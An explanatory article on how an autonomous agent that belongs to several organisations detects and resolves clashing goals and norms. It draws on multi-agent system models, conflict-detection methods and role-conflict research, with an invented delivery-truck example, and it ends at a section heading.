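# Goal conflicts when one autonomous agent belongs to several organisations

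## What does it mean for one agent to belong to several organisations?

An autonomous agent is a system, or in some settings a person, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. One agent can work inside several organisations at once, much as a person can hold two part-time jobs. Conflicts arise when the agent cannot do everything the organisations want. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems (systems in which many agents interact) have built formal models of membership. Economists, lawyers and psychologists have worked on related problems, mostly with people as the agents.

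In an invented example, a delivery-planning agent controls one truck, which is available for ten hours on Friday. The agent belongs to a relief consortium, in which charities share vehicles after floods and storms, and to a retail cooperative, in which small shops share the cost of restocking. The cooperative has booked six hours on Friday for chilled food. On Thursday evening, the consortium asks for eight hours on the same day to take drinking water to a flooded town. Together, the booking and the request total fourteen hours, four more than the truck has available.

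The consortium and the cooperative are both organisations, meaning lasting arrangements of roles, goals and rules through which several agents work together. A role is a position in an organisation, with its own tasks, rights and duties. The truck agent is an "emergency carrier" in the consortium and a "scheduled haulier" in the cooperative. Norms (obligations, prohibitions and permissions) usually apply to an agent through its role. Suppose the consortium obliges emergency carriers to answer every call within a day, and the cooperative forbids scheduled hauliers from leaving chilled food in the depot overnight. If the agent cannot comply with both on Friday, it faces a norm conflict. It also faces a goal conflict, because each hour it spends on one organisation's goal hinders the other's.

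Unlike a norm, a commitment is a promise by one agent to another to bring something about, such as the truck agent's promise to a particular shop manager that the milk will arrive by noon. The agent can keep, renegotiate or break that promise, which would exist even if the cooperative had no rule about milk. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and to which it answers. It matters whether the consortium and the cooperative are the truck agent's principals or just organisations it has joined, and the example does not yet settle this.

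### Three models of membership

The simplest of the well-known models is Agent/Group/Role (AGR), named after its three basic concepts. *From Agents to Organizations* (Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel, 2003) pointed out that in a typical multi-agent system of the time, any agent could contact any other, which made large systems insecure and hard to predict. It proposed using these concepts to describe a system by its organisation first.

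In AGR every agent belongs to at least one group and may belong to several. It must request and play a role in each group it joins. Roles are local to groups, so the model's basic statement is plays(*a*, *r*, *g*), meaning that agent *a* plays role *r* in group *g*. If the consortium and the cooperative are two groups, describing the truck agent's position takes two such statements. The statements are independent, so being a haulier in the cooperative gives the agent no role in the consortium.

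Agents may also exchange messages only if they share a group, and outsiders cannot see a group's structure. Ferber and his co-authors wanted this opacity for security. Under these rules, the consortium's dispatcher and the cooperative's booking clerk cannot compare plans unless someone creates a group that contains them both. The truck agent may be the only party that can see both requests, and if it does not report a clash, the others may discover it only when a load fails to arrive.

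AGR also leaves beliefs, desires and goals out of its description of an organisation. The agent inside a role may be "as reactive as an ant, or as clever as a human". This makes the model very general, and researchers still use it. *Towards an ABM on Proactive Community Adaptation for Climate Change* (2025) adopts it for a simulation in which agents are again free to join several groups. But without goals, the model can record that the truck agent belongs to two groups but not that the groups want incompatible things. The survey *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) lists as a disadvantage of AGR that agents with many roles become internally complex, and adds that sharing roles between groups can overload an agent, as happens to the truck agent on Friday.

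OperA, a model from Utrecht University, includes goals for both the organisation and the agent, and keeps the two sets separate. Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (2002) described an early version in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies*, and Dignum, Dignum and Meyer (2004) introduced it under its present name in *An agent-mediated approach to the support of knowledge sharing in organizations*. An organisation's designers break its overall objectives into objectives for roles, and treat whoever fills a role as a black box. The agent has its own goals and takes on a role, possibly in several societies, to help reach them. It may not know or care about the organisation's overall purpose. Dignum and Dignum (2018) kept this separation in *A Logic of Agent Organizations* and assumed that agents need not share the organisation's objectives.

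A "social contract" joins the agent to the organisation. It specifies the role, its rules, the period, the price or conditions, and the sanctions for misconduct. In *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (2005), Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum compared it to a labour contract and gave an example from a scientific conference. Anne joins the programme committee on the standard terms. Bob takes the same role but negotiates a clause that limits him to reviewing three papers, while other members review five. Their notation writes a social contract as a triple ⟨*a*, *r*, *CC*⟩ of agent, role and contract clauses. Anne's set of clauses is empty, and Bob's contains only the three-paper limit.

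A clause like Bob's is the natural place for an agent to make room for its other memberships. If the truck agent had joined the cooperative on the condition that it owed no deliveries on days of declared emergency, Thursday's call would have caused no conflict. The contract logic of Dignum and colleagues also allows for failure. An obligation in this logic marks the outcome that the society prefers but doesn't guarantee it. An agent that falls short enters a state of violation, and a sanction is a further obligation that clears the violation once the agent fulfils it. So if both organisations have written down their sanctions, the truck agent at least knows what sanction each missed delivery would bring.

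The third model, MOISE+, adds rules about which roles one agent may hold together. In *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) use a football team to illustrate the model. In MOISE+, the compatibility relation ρ*a* ⋈ ρ*b* means that an agent playing role ρ*a* may also play role ρ*b*. By default, two roles are incompatible unless the specification makes them compatible. A designer can limit a compatibility to roles within one group or extend it across groups.

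*Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) shows software applying these rules. Edmilson, a back in the defence group, tries to become goalkeeper as well, but the program rejects the attempt because the two roles are incompatible. Cafu, a midfielder in the attack group, may lead that group, but the program rejects his attempt to lead the defence group because midfielder and leader are compatible only within a single group.

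MOISE+ has a second device, for clashes that arise after an agent has taken up its roles. The designer groups goals into missions, obliges or permits the holders of a role to commit to certain missions, and can then rank the missions by preference. In the football team, an attack on goal ranks above the substitution of a player, so an agent permitted to do both must attend to the attack first. With these two devices, an organisation can keep an agent out of positions that clash and set which task comes first when tasks clash anyway, which is much of what it can do about internal conflicts. MOISE+ explicitly leaves out the agent's own goals and whether the agent will follow the norms.

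Newer work on MOISE+ has tended to make simplifying assumptions that remove the question. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) uses MOISE+ roles and missions to steer agents that learn by trial and reward. Its mathematical model gives each agent exactly one role, which is convenient for training but rules out conflicts between roles held by the same agent.

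### No common rule-maker

All three models can describe an agent with several roles, and two of them contain rules for roles that clash. OperA also has a conflict relation, under which a banker, for example, may not be a seller at the same time. But every such rule is part of a specification that binds only those who have accepted it.

Suppose the consortium declares the role of emergency carrier incompatible with commercial haulage. The cooperative's software does not use the consortium's specification, so it will go on assigning deliveries to the truck agent. Or suppose the consortium ranks flood relief above every other task, while the cooperative ranks chilled food first. Each ranking is consistent on its own, but together they require the agent to put two different jobs first, and neither organisation has the authority to correct the other.

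AGR allows constraints that reach across groups. In an example from Ferber and colleagues, delegates of small groups, such as regions, automatically become representatives in a larger one. This works because a single designer specifies both groups, but the consortium and the cooperative have no common designer.

An organisation can act on its own to limit conflicts from its members' outside ties. In the conference example of Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, a reviewer who receives a colleague's paper must refuse to review it. This rule protects the conference well enough without cooperation from the university where the two colleagues work, but it doesn't help the reviewer if the university has ordered her to write the review. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also list the usual ways in which different kinds of society resolve conflicts: supervision in a hierarchy, reciprocity and reputation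 in a network, and bargaining in a market, with the courts as a last resort. Two independent organisations have no shared supervisor, so the truck agent is left with bargaining, its reputation, and whatever law applies to all three parties.

*Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (Soyez, Morvan and colleagues, 2026) models automated vehicles that move containers around a port. Each vehicle controls itself and has local goals that may contradict those of the whole fleet. A vehicle that can no longer carry out its mission reports this to the level above, which gives the mission to another vehicle. The truck agent has two parallel levels above it, and each can reassign only its own work. The paper adopts a US Department of Defense classification in which a "virtual" system of systems has no central management or agreed purpose, but it sets that type aside and deals mainly with systems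 that have a manager or a directing centre.

Agents on the web normally have no central authority over them. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) notes that they cross jurisdictions and that no one can control them all. In its example, a patient registered at a clinic in one state wants a vaccination near his home in another, and the two states have different health policies and record formats. Agents acting for patients and doctors would have to cope with these inconsistencies, which the paper treats as an open research problem. It mentions one partial remedy, a vaccination certificate that the European Commission proposed for recognition by all member states. Organisations can therefore have a common rule-maker if they already sit under one or agree to create one. The consortium and the cooperative could sign a joint protocol for emergencies,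 but until they do, the agent has to make the decision about Friday.

### Members and delegates

How the agent should decide depends on whose goals it pursues. An agent is a member if it has goals besides the organisation's. The agents in OperA are members, and they join an organisation because the role serves their own goals.

*A Formal Framework of Virtual Organisations as Agent Societies* (McGinnis, Stathis and Toni, 2010) deals with delegates, agents that act only for those they serve and have no stake of their own. In its main example, a ministry official needs to find the cause of an oil spill at sea. Software agents acting for the ministry, a satellite company and an image-processing firm negotiate the services, agree a contract, and dissolve their temporary organisation once the work is done. The ministry's agent has goals, such as buying a satellite image, only because the ministry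 has them. The paper's notation records an agent's name, roles and goals but not where the goals came from, so a member and a delegate can have identical descriptions.

Members and delegates should sometimes act differently. Suppose that the cooperative pays the truck agent 900 euros for Friday's work and the consortium pays nothing. If the agent is a member that has to cover its own fuel and repairs, it can fairly consider the fee, though not the fee alone when a town has no drinking water. If the agent is a delegate, which the two organisations set up together to share a truck, its own income is no reason to favour either load. It should consider how much each principal loses if its load has to wait, because letting the fee decide would put the agent's interests ahead of theirs.

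Members and delegates also differ when the claims on them are evenly balanced. A member may follow its own preference, provided that it keeps its promises. A delegate has no preference of its own to follow and no obvious right to favour one of two equal principals, so it has a stronger reason to refer the conflict to both or to apply a rule that both accepted beforehand. A member can also reasonably leave an organisation when the disadvantages of belonging outweigh the benefits. A delegate gains nothing by leaving and may strand the people who rely on it, so the reason for leaving has to be those people's interests or duties that it cannot otherwise meet.

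Many agents fall between the two. The satellite company's agent is a delegate of the company, and the company is a member of the temporary organisation. When such an agent has to choose between two organisations, it considers its owner's interests where a member would consider its own goals, and it can consult its owner.

### What the agent can do

The truck agent has six possible responses on Thursday evening, and it can combine them. It can weigh the two requests by putting a value on the water and on the groceries and choosing the plan with the highest total. It can rank the two duties and put the more important one first, however large the other load is. It can divide the ten hours, perhaps six for the consortium and four for the cooperative, so that each organisation gets part of what it asked for. It can renegotiate the booking, which resolves the conflict if the shops can wait until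 Saturday. It can disclose to both organisations that Friday's hours are in dispute, so that neither relies on a truck that may not come. Or it can leave one organisation, which will probably not help anyone by Friday but may prevent the next conflict.

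## How do conflicts between memberships arise, and how can an agent detect them?

The truck agent could find its conflict on Thursday evening by adding six hours to eight. Other conflicts are harder to find, because some appear only once the agent works out what its actions will cause, and others depend on facts that an organisation has not shared. An agent that misses a conflict may make promises to two organisations and be able to keep only one of them.

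*Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), which compares AI systems with human institutions, points out that an agent belongs to a single system of norms only in an ideal case. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) explains that Hamner Hill, who developed ideas of the jurist Hans Kelsen, used a separate term, "normative competition", for conflicts between the norms of distinct systems. The term covers any conflict between the consortium's norms and the cooperative's, whatever its cause.

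### Four causes of conflict

Conflicts often arise because a shared resource runs short, as the truck's hours do on Friday. Vouros (2015), in *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, describes a similar case in which AgentX joins a team designing a new product while it has other commitments at work and belongs to other groups outside work. Vouros calls two roles incompatible with respect to a resource if a single agent cannot share the resource between their tasks. When the resource is time, the agent must schedule the two roles' tasks in periods that do not overlap. A larger supply removes this sort of conflict, and four extra hours on Friday would be enough for the truck agent.

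Conflicts also arise when two desired outcomes exclude each other. Suppose the depot has one cold room, which the consortium wants at −20 °C to freeze ice packs and the cooperative wants at 4 °C to store milk. Neither has forbidden anything, and extra hours would not help, because the room cannot be at both temperatures at once. If each organisation has made its temperature an obligation, the agent has a norm conflict as well as a goal conflict. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) defines norm conflicts to include cases where two obligations conflict only because the agent cannot fulfil both at once.

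In other cases, one organisation requires what another forbids. The consortium might require its carriers to drive at night during a flood, while the cooperative forbids its hauliers to drive after dark. The usual test for such a conflict is whether the agent can comply with both norms. Hill considered this too narrow, and counted any interaction that stops a norm from serving its function as a conflict. If the cooperative merely permits its hauliers to refuse night work, the agent can comply with both organisations by driving and never using the permission. There is no conflict under the usual test, but the permission has become useless. Hill's wider definition matters most to a member, which may have joined the cooperative because of that permission. A delegate loses nothing by working at night, unless the permission was meant to protect one of its principals.

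Finally, an agent may owe information to one organisation and have to keep it confidential for another. Suppose the truck agent learns from the cooperative's confidential orders that a shop will close next month. The consortium requires its members to report buildings that will soon be empty, because they could serve as shelters. The agent now breaks a rule whether it reports the shop or stays silent. This conflict began when the agent learned of the closure, without anyone making a new request. A mistake here is also harder to repair than a late delivery, because the agent cannot take back a secret once it has shared it.

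### Direct and indirect conflicts

*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017) surveys methods for finding norm conflicts and separates direct conflicts from indirect ones. Anyone can see a direct conflict by comparing the norms themselves, such as O*p*, which requires the agent to do *p*, and F*p*, which forbids it. The two rules about night driving conflict directly.

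An agent can detect an indirect conflict only if it knows how the actions are related, especially what effects they have. If the agent must do *q* and must not do *p*, the norms look compatible until it learns that doing *q* brings about *p*. The consortium's rule about answering calls within a day conflicts indirectly with the cooperative's rule about chilled food in the depot overnight. Neither rule mentions the other's subject, so the agent has to know how long the trip takes to see that it cannot comply with both.

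An indirect conflict can arise when one action is a special case of another, a part of it, or a precondition for it, or when the agent cannot do both at once. Norms can also reach an agent through the structure of an organisation. In one example from the survey, a permission for a university extends to an institute within it, then to the institute's professors, including John. Of the 28 papers that Santos and colleagues classified by the kind of conflict detected, 18 present methods that can detect at least some indirect conflicts. All these methods need a designer to write down the relevant relations first, which is awkward when the knowledge is spread across two organisations. For example, the consortium's staff may know that a water tank fits on the truck only without its refrigeration unit, while the cooperative's staff know which goods need the unit.

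Whether an agent can avoid a conflict also depends on how far the two norms overlap. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) builds on a 1958 classification by Ross, which separates norms about the same behaviour, norms where one behaviour entails the other, and norms whose behaviours only partly overlap. If the cooperative forbids all night driving, the agent cannot obey the consortium's order to drive to a flooded town at night without breaking that rule. If the cooperative forbids night driving only on hill roads, the agent can look for a route through the valley.

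### Tracing goals through their plans

Goals can interfere with each other even when no norm is involved. Researchers have studied this in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which have beliefs about the world, goals they want to achieve (desires), and plans they have committed to carrying out (intentions). A BDI agent usually has a library with several ready-made plans for each goal. A plan consists of actions and subgoals, and each subgoal has its own plans, so goals and plans form a tree with alternating levels.

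Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, used this tree to find cases where pursuing one goal undoes a condition that another goal depends on. The agent starts with the effects of individual actions and passes summaries of them up the tree. A plan definitely has an effect if any of its steps definitely has it, because the agent must carry out every step. A goal definitely has an effect only if all its plans do, because the agent will choose just one of them. If only some of the plans have the effect, it is possible but not definite.

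Suppose the truck agent has two plans for getting water to the flooded town. It can remove its refrigeration unit to make room for a tank, then drive the tank there and back in eight hours. Or it can keep the unit and take bottled water to a railway yard in three hours. Removing the unit is a possible effect of the water goal. The chilled-food goal requires the unit until the last delivery, so the two goals may interfere. If the railway closes, only the tank plan is left, and the effect becomes definite. Given enough time, the agent could still finish the food deliveries before removing the unit. Thangarajah and colleagues similarly protected conditions by scheduling goals and plan steps around them.

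The agent can pass resource needs up the tree in the same way, with a lower and an upper figure for each goal. The lower figure assumes the plan that uses the least of the resource, and the upper figure assumes the plan that uses the most. The water goal takes between three and eight hours. If the agent can either leave all the food at a central shop in four hours or visit every shop in six, the food goal takes between four and six. The lower figures add up to seven hours and the upper ones to fourteen. With ten hours available, a conflict is possible, but the agent can avoid it by choosing its plans carefully. If the railway closes, the lower total rises to twelve hours, so a conflict is definite and the agent has to tell someone or drop something.

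This method suits an agent with several memberships because it works no matter who set the goals. A member's tree can include its own goals, such as having the truck serviced, alongside the organisations' goals, while a delegate's tree has only its principals' goals. However, someone must list the effects of every action, and the summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. Agent platforms were also slow to adopt such checks. Years after the 2003 paper, its co-author Winikoff wrote in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that they were "surprisingly naive in their handling of interactions between goals".

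### A research agent with two contracts

NoA is a design for agents that reason about norms as well as goals. *Norm Refinement* (Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, 2006) illustrates it with an agent that represents a research organisation. Under a contract with a company, the organisation must deliver an analysis of the company's data and must not disclose the data or exceed the budget. The analysis requires an online service from one of two providers. A non-profit provider offers the service free but requires users to make their data public. A commercial provider does not require this but charges more than the budget allows.

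Like the BDI agents above, a NoA agent has ready-made plans with lists of their effects. It tests each plan *p* against three sets: the actions that its norms currently forbid (*TF*), the states of affairs that they forbid (*SF*), and the states that they oblige it to achieve (*SO*). The plan is consistent if and only if

- *p* ∉ *TF*,
- *SF* ∩ effects(*p*) = ∅, and
- *SO* ∩ neg_effects(*p*) = ∅.

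The plan must not be a forbidden action, bring about a forbidden state, or undo a state that the agent has to achieve. Using either service fails the second condition, because the free service makes the data public and the commercial service breaks the budget. The third condition would matter if, for example, the company also required the researchers to keep the original data and a service deleted its input after the analysis.

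NoA then grades the obligation itself by looking at all the plans that would fulfil it. An obligation is strongly consistent if every such plan is consistent, weakly consistent if at least one is, and inconsistent if none is. As the contract stands, the obligation to deliver the analysis is inconsistent. The company could change this by relaxing its terms:

| Company's terms | Free service | Commercial service | Obligation to deliver the analysis |
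|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Disclosure allowed | Consistent | Inconsistent | Weakly consistent |
| Budget raised | Inconsistent | Consistent | Weakly consistent |
| Both changes | Consistent | Consistent | Strongly consistent |

Under weak consistency, the agent can do its job without breaking a norm if it picks the right plan. Kollingbaum and colleagues use the levels of consistency to guide renegotiation. An agent can also apply the test before it signs a second contract. The free provider's contract would oblige the agent to publish the data, and the agent can fulfil that obligation only by doing what the company forbids.

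NoA labels inconsistent plans but keeps them among the agent's options, and the agent decides whether to honour its norms or act against them. The test can miss conflicts if the lists of effects are incomplete. It would find no conflict between the truck agent's two Friday jobs unless the designer had recorded the hours each trip takes, because neither trip brings about a forbidden state.

### Checks at design time and at run time

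Designers can look for conflicts at design time, before any agent starts work, or agents can look for them at run time, as they work. Günay and Yolum (2013), in *Engineering Conflict-Free Multiagent Systems*, show what each kind of check can find. They describe a role as a set of commitments of the form C(*x*, *y*, *q*, *p*), in which agent *x* promises agent *y* to bring about *p* if *q* holds. Two commitments of the same agent conflict if their conditions can hold together but their promised results cannot. The two promises may be to different parties, so the definition also covers an agent that belongs to two organisations.

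Günay and Yolum's main example is a conference at which reviewers must not know who wrote the papers. Members of the programme committee promise not to look at the authors' names, but the chair has to see the names to assign reviewers. Neither role contains a conflict by itself, but an agent that held both would have to break a commitment. Günay and Yolum call such roles mutually exclusive and advise designers not to let one agent hold both.

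Some conflicts need a milder remedy. Authors may not read other people's submissions, but committee members must read the papers the chair assigns them. For an agent who is both, the designer can state that the committee member's commitment overrides the author's. In other cases, more exact wording is enough. A member who promises to review every assigned paper, and never to review a colleague's, has a conflict as soon as the chair assigns her a colleague's paper. Limiting the first promise to papers not written by colleagues removes the conflict.

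However, none of these checks would detect that the chair will assign five papers to a member with time for three, because nobody knows the number of submissions in advance. Similarly, a professor's duties to lecture and to attend conferences conflict only when both fall on the same day. Günay and Yolum therefore add a run-time test, which counts a set of commitments as feasible if events could still unfold so that the agents fulfil all of them.

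Design-time checks are also harder when the organisations are independent, because someone has to have both sets of rules. In their survey, Santos and colleagues found only one approach to conflicts between institutions, by Tingting Li, and it concentrates on institutions with a common governance. The consortium and the cooperative have no common governance, so the truck agent or its owner may be the first to hold both contracts. The contracts are best compared just before the agent joins the second organisation. If they are in ordinary prose, software can do part of the comparison. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a semi-automatic tool by Aires and colleagues that extracts norms from contracts and sorts potential conflicts into types, such as a permission against a prohibition.

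Guaranteeing at design time that norms will never conflict can also be computationally intractable, meaning the work grows too fast to be practical. According to the survey, Gaertner and colleagues proved this for their model of norms. Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that designers cannot give this guarantee even in simple scenarios. They prefer to build agents that can handle conflicts as they occur, so that nobody has to foresee every exceptional situation.

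But a run-time check may come too late. If the truck agent discovers the clash on Friday morning with the milk already on board, it has fewer choices than it had on Thursday. Belchior and da Silva (2017), in *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios*, examine possible sequences of events in advance to find conflicts that would otherwise emerge only at run time.

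### When every pair is compatible

Santos and colleagues found that all the detection methods in their survey compare norms two at a time, although some conflicts involve three or more. Suppose that on another Friday the consortium, the cooperative and a food bank each ask the truck agent for four hours. Any two requests take eight of the ten available hours, but all three take twelve, so an agent that checks only pairs will miss the conflict and accept all three.

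The research agent's problem has the same structure, because the agent can meet any two of its three demands but not all three. It can deliver the analysis and keep the data secret by paying the commercial provider, deliver the analysis and stay within budget by using the free service, or keep the data secret and stay within budget by delivering nothing.

The survey's finding is therefore a little too sweeping. NoA classifies conflicts by comparing pairs of norms, but its consistency levels expose this clash because they cover every plan and prohibition. They would still miss the conflict among the three four-hour requests, since NoA grades each obligation separately and each request is harmless on its own. Adding up the hours in a goal tree would catch it, as would Günay and Yolum's feasibility test, which covers a whole set of commitments, though they leave the method of computing it to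 other work.

Conflicts that cannot be detected by adding up the use of a resource need a different approach. Silvestre and da Silva (2016), in *Verifying Conflicts among Multiple Norms in Multi-agent Systems*, give an example in which an agent must wear a red shirt, must not wear red trousers, and must wear a shirt and trousers of the same colour. Their program rewrites all norms as permissions and groups those that share a context, an agent and an action. Within each group, it checks whether every pair of norms can be satisfied together, then every set of three, and so on up to the whole group. The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of 14 norms has more than 16,000, and Silvestre and da Silva called the time their program needed for such a group "tremendous".

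Grouping the norms keeps the number of combinations down, but it can make the program miss conflicts between an agent's two memberships. A context can be an organisation, and the program relies on the assumption that norms from different contexts never conflict. It would put the consortium's norms in one group and the cooperative's in another, and never compare them. A user could avoid this by assigning both sets of norms to one shared context, but the groups would be larger. Even then, the program would find only direct conflicts.

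Other methods test a whole set of demands together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) looks for situations from which every possible continuation breaks at least one rule. The truck agent, for example, might have to set out within an hour of a flood alarm and also stay on its delivery route while it has chilled food on board. It can obey both rules unless an alarm sounds in the middle of a long round. The method translates the rules into logical formulas and searches for moments when an event triggers an obligation that other rules have already blocked. Any conflict it reports is real, but it may miss some.

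Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, start from the agent's plans. Their agent helps people respond to an earthquake and has two goals: to run a hospital and to set up a camp for survivors. One norm forbids building a shelter soon after shocks, and another requires the agent to stop distributing water for a time if it detects poison. The second norm does not mention the hospital, but the hospital needs water. The agent generates plans for all its goals and norms together and records which of them each plan satisfies or violates. If no plan satisfies them all, they conflict, however many are involved. The method also detects indirect conflicts, because the agent tracks the effects of each action through the plan. It does not directly show which few demands cause a conflict, which an agent would need to know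 to renegotiate them.

### When organisations keep their goals private

All these methods cover only the demands that the agent knows about, so even if those are compatible, a demand it has not seen could still conflict with them. If the known demands already clash, learning of more demands will not resolve the conflict, although learning of an exception or a spare truck might.

An agent often receives a request without the goal behind it. The consortium's dispatcher may ask for the truck at eight o'clock without explaining that the only bridge into town closes at ten. The truck agent may then see little harm in delivering the milk first and arriving at eleven, even though this would defeat the purpose of the trip.

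Differences in language can hide a conflict too. In Vouros's model, agents in different roles do not tell each other their preferences or payoffs, and they may use different names for the same period of the day. AgentX calls two periods *P*1 and *P*2 and prefers *P*1. The coordinator of its team calls them *X*1 and *X*2 and prefers *X*1. *P*1 is the same period as *X*2, so the two agents want different times, but they seem to agree if AgentX assumes that the numbers match.

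Other agents' workloads are often private as well. Günay and Yolum note that an agent that wants to pass on a task may not know whether the recipient has the ability or resources to do it. If the truck agent plans to hand the chilled food to another haulier, it may not know that this haulier has also promised to work for the consortium on Friday. Günay and Yolum recommend that the two agents communicate before the handover.

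When organisations keep their goals secret, a member can still check their demands against its own goals, but a delegate can only compare its principals' instructions with one another. If those instructions leave out the reasons, the delegate may miss a conflict. Both can ask the organisations narrow questions. The truck agent, for example, can ask the dispatcher whether eleven o'clock would be too late, and a "yes" reveals the conflict even if the dispatcher never mentions the bridge.

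## How do people choose when two organisations expect incompatible things?

Once the truck agent has found the clash on Friday, it still has to choose. Since the 1950s, social scientists have studied how people make such choices. They use the term role conflict for incompatible expectations placed on one role-holder. According to the encyclopedia article *Role Theory*, Neal Gross, Robert Kahn and their colleagues showed that people in formal organisations often face opposing demands from powerful people. This finding challenged the assumption of many earlier sociologists that people broadly agree on what each position requires.

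Kahn and colleagues described how such pressure builds up in *Organizational Stress* (1964), and King explains their model in a thesis on school superintendents in Newfoundland. The people around a role-holder compare what he seems to be doing with how they expect him to do the job, and press him to correct the difference. He experiences the pressure, perhaps as conflict, and responds by complying, coping otherwise, or developing symptoms of stress. They adjust their demands according to his response, and the cycle repeats.

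The model distinguishes between what others expect of a person (the sent role) and what the person thinks they expect (the received role). People act on the received role, and two people can interpret the same demands differently. A manager may therefore feel torn between compatible demands, or miss a real conflict, as the truck agent would if nobody told it when the bridge closes.

### Conflict within a role and between roles

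A school superintendent has a conflict within one role if the teachers expect him to support a pay rise and the school board expects him to oppose it. If the board wants him at evening meetings and his family wants him at home, the conflict is between roles, as it is for the truck agent.

Researchers often divide role conflict further. Pandey and Kumar (1997), in *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict*, list four kinds: one person makes incompatible demands, two people make incompatible demands on the same role, two roles conflict, or a role conflicts with the holder's own values. Only a member can fully have the last kind, because a delegate has no goals of its own that a role could conflict with. The four kinds are harder to separate in practice. When Pandey and Kumar tested their questionnaire, the answers fitted three dimensions better than four.

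Most of the evidence below comes from people with a single employer. When two of their superiors disagree, someone higher up can usually settle it, but nobody can settle a disagreement between the consortium and the cooperative.

### Legitimacy, sanctions and orientation

Gross, Mason and McEachern published the best-known theory of how people resolve role conflicts in *Explorations in Role Analysis* (1958). They assumed that someone who faces two incompatible expectations judges the legitimacy and the sanctions of each. An expectation is legitimate if the person feels that others have a right to hold it, and it carries sanctions if he thinks they would punish him for ignoring it. Each expectation can be legitimate or not, and can carry strong sanctions or not, which gives sixteen types of conflict.

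The person can then conform to A, conform to B, compromise by doing part of each, or avoid both. His choice depends on his orientation. Someone with a moral orientation decides by how legitimate the expectations are and disregards the sanctions. Someone with an expedient orientation tries to minimise sanctions, and considers legitimacy only if neither expectation carries strong ones. Someone with a mixed orientation, which Gross and his co-authors called "moral-expedient", weighs both. The table gives the predictions for six of the types.

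| Legitimate | Strong sanctions | Moral | Expedient | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | Compromise | Compromise | Compromise |
| Both | Only A | Compromise | A | A |
| Only A | Both | A | Compromise | A |
| Only A | Only B | A | B | Compromise |
| Only A | Neither | A | A | A |
| Neither | Neither | Avoid both | Avoid both | Avoid both |

Suppose a human dispatcher ran the truck and considered both of Friday's requests legitimate. The cooperative fines hauliers heavily for missed deliveries, and the consortium does not penalise carriers who stay away. This case fits the second row, with the cooperative's booking as A. A moral dispatcher would divide the day, while an expedient or mixed one would deliver the groceries. The theory has no separate variable for how much each load matters. The town's need for water affects the prediction only if it changes what the dispatcher thinks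 the consortium has a right to ask, or what he thinks will happen to him if he refuses.

### How well the theory predicts

Gross and his co-authors tested the theory by interviewing 105 school superintendents in Massachusetts about four situations: hiring and promoting staff, dividing evenings between work and family, recommending teachers' pay, and setting priorities in the budget. The theory correctly predicted about 91 per cent of the choices that superintendents with a conflict reported.

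Much simpler models did nearly as well. *An Analysis of Selected Role Conflict Variables* (Rilehert, 1961) reports that when Gross and his co-authors ignored orientation and used sanctions alone, they predicted 87, 79, 75 and 87 per cent of choices in the four situations, an average of 82. Legitimacy alone was less reliable, falling to 27 per cent in one situation, and using both did not improve on sanctions alone. So most of the theory's success came from knowing whom the superintendent expected to punish him, and orientation accounts for most of the remaining gain.

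However, Gross and his co-authors inferred each superintendent's orientation from how absolute he considered various duties of his job to be. The superintendents also described the pressures and their choices in the same interviews, so a man who had sided with the school board might have remembered the board as more threatening than it was. The study also tested the theory against the choices superintendents reported, which may differ from the ones they made.

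Later tests were less successful. Miller and Shull asked business and labour leaders about role conflicts and predicted 71 per cent of choices from legitimacy and sanctions together. Ehrlich studied state police troopers in five situations, such as whether to report a negligent colleague. Legitimacy predicted between 0 and 72 per cent of their choices, depending on the situation. Predictions based on how strongly others insisted on an expectation were slightly worse, and adding this measure to legitimacy made no difference.

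Rilehert gave a questionnaire with similar situations to 58 police recruits in their first week of training. The recruits said what they thought each of nine groups, including their families, the press and their commanders, expected of troopers, and what they themselves would probably do. Legitimacy was only weakly associated with the choices, with coefficients from 0.08 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 0.71. Sanctions were no more strongly associated with them. But this is weak evidence against the theory, because Rilehert included recruits who saw no conflict at all, and none of the 58 had yet worked as a trooper.

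The studies also measured legitimacy differently. Rilehert illustrates this with a police post whose commander made troopers wash their patrol cars after every patrol, even if the cars were clean. Gross and his co-authors would have asked whether the commander had a right to expect this. Miller and Shull would have asked whether it was "right and reasonable", and Ehrlich would have asked whether the troopers were accountable to the commander for it. A trooper could easily say that he was accountable for washing a clean car but that the expectation was not right and reasonable, so the studies' results are not strictly comparable.

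Gross and his co-authors treated compromise as one of four possible outcomes. In 1981, Evert van de Vliert revised their theory by arranging the responses in steps. In his version, people first try to choose one expectation, based on legitimacy and sanctions. They compromise if they cannot choose, and avoid both expectations only if they cannot compromise either.

Another revision allows for more than two expectations, which the truck agent would need on the Friday when a food bank also asks for four hours. *A generalization of the role expectation conflict theory with a methodological analysis* (1992) proves that the extended theory is consistent, that none of its four axioms follows from the others, and that the original theory is a special case of it. These results concern the theory's logic, and experiments would have to test whether people who face three or four demands behave as it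 predicts.

### Strain and job performance

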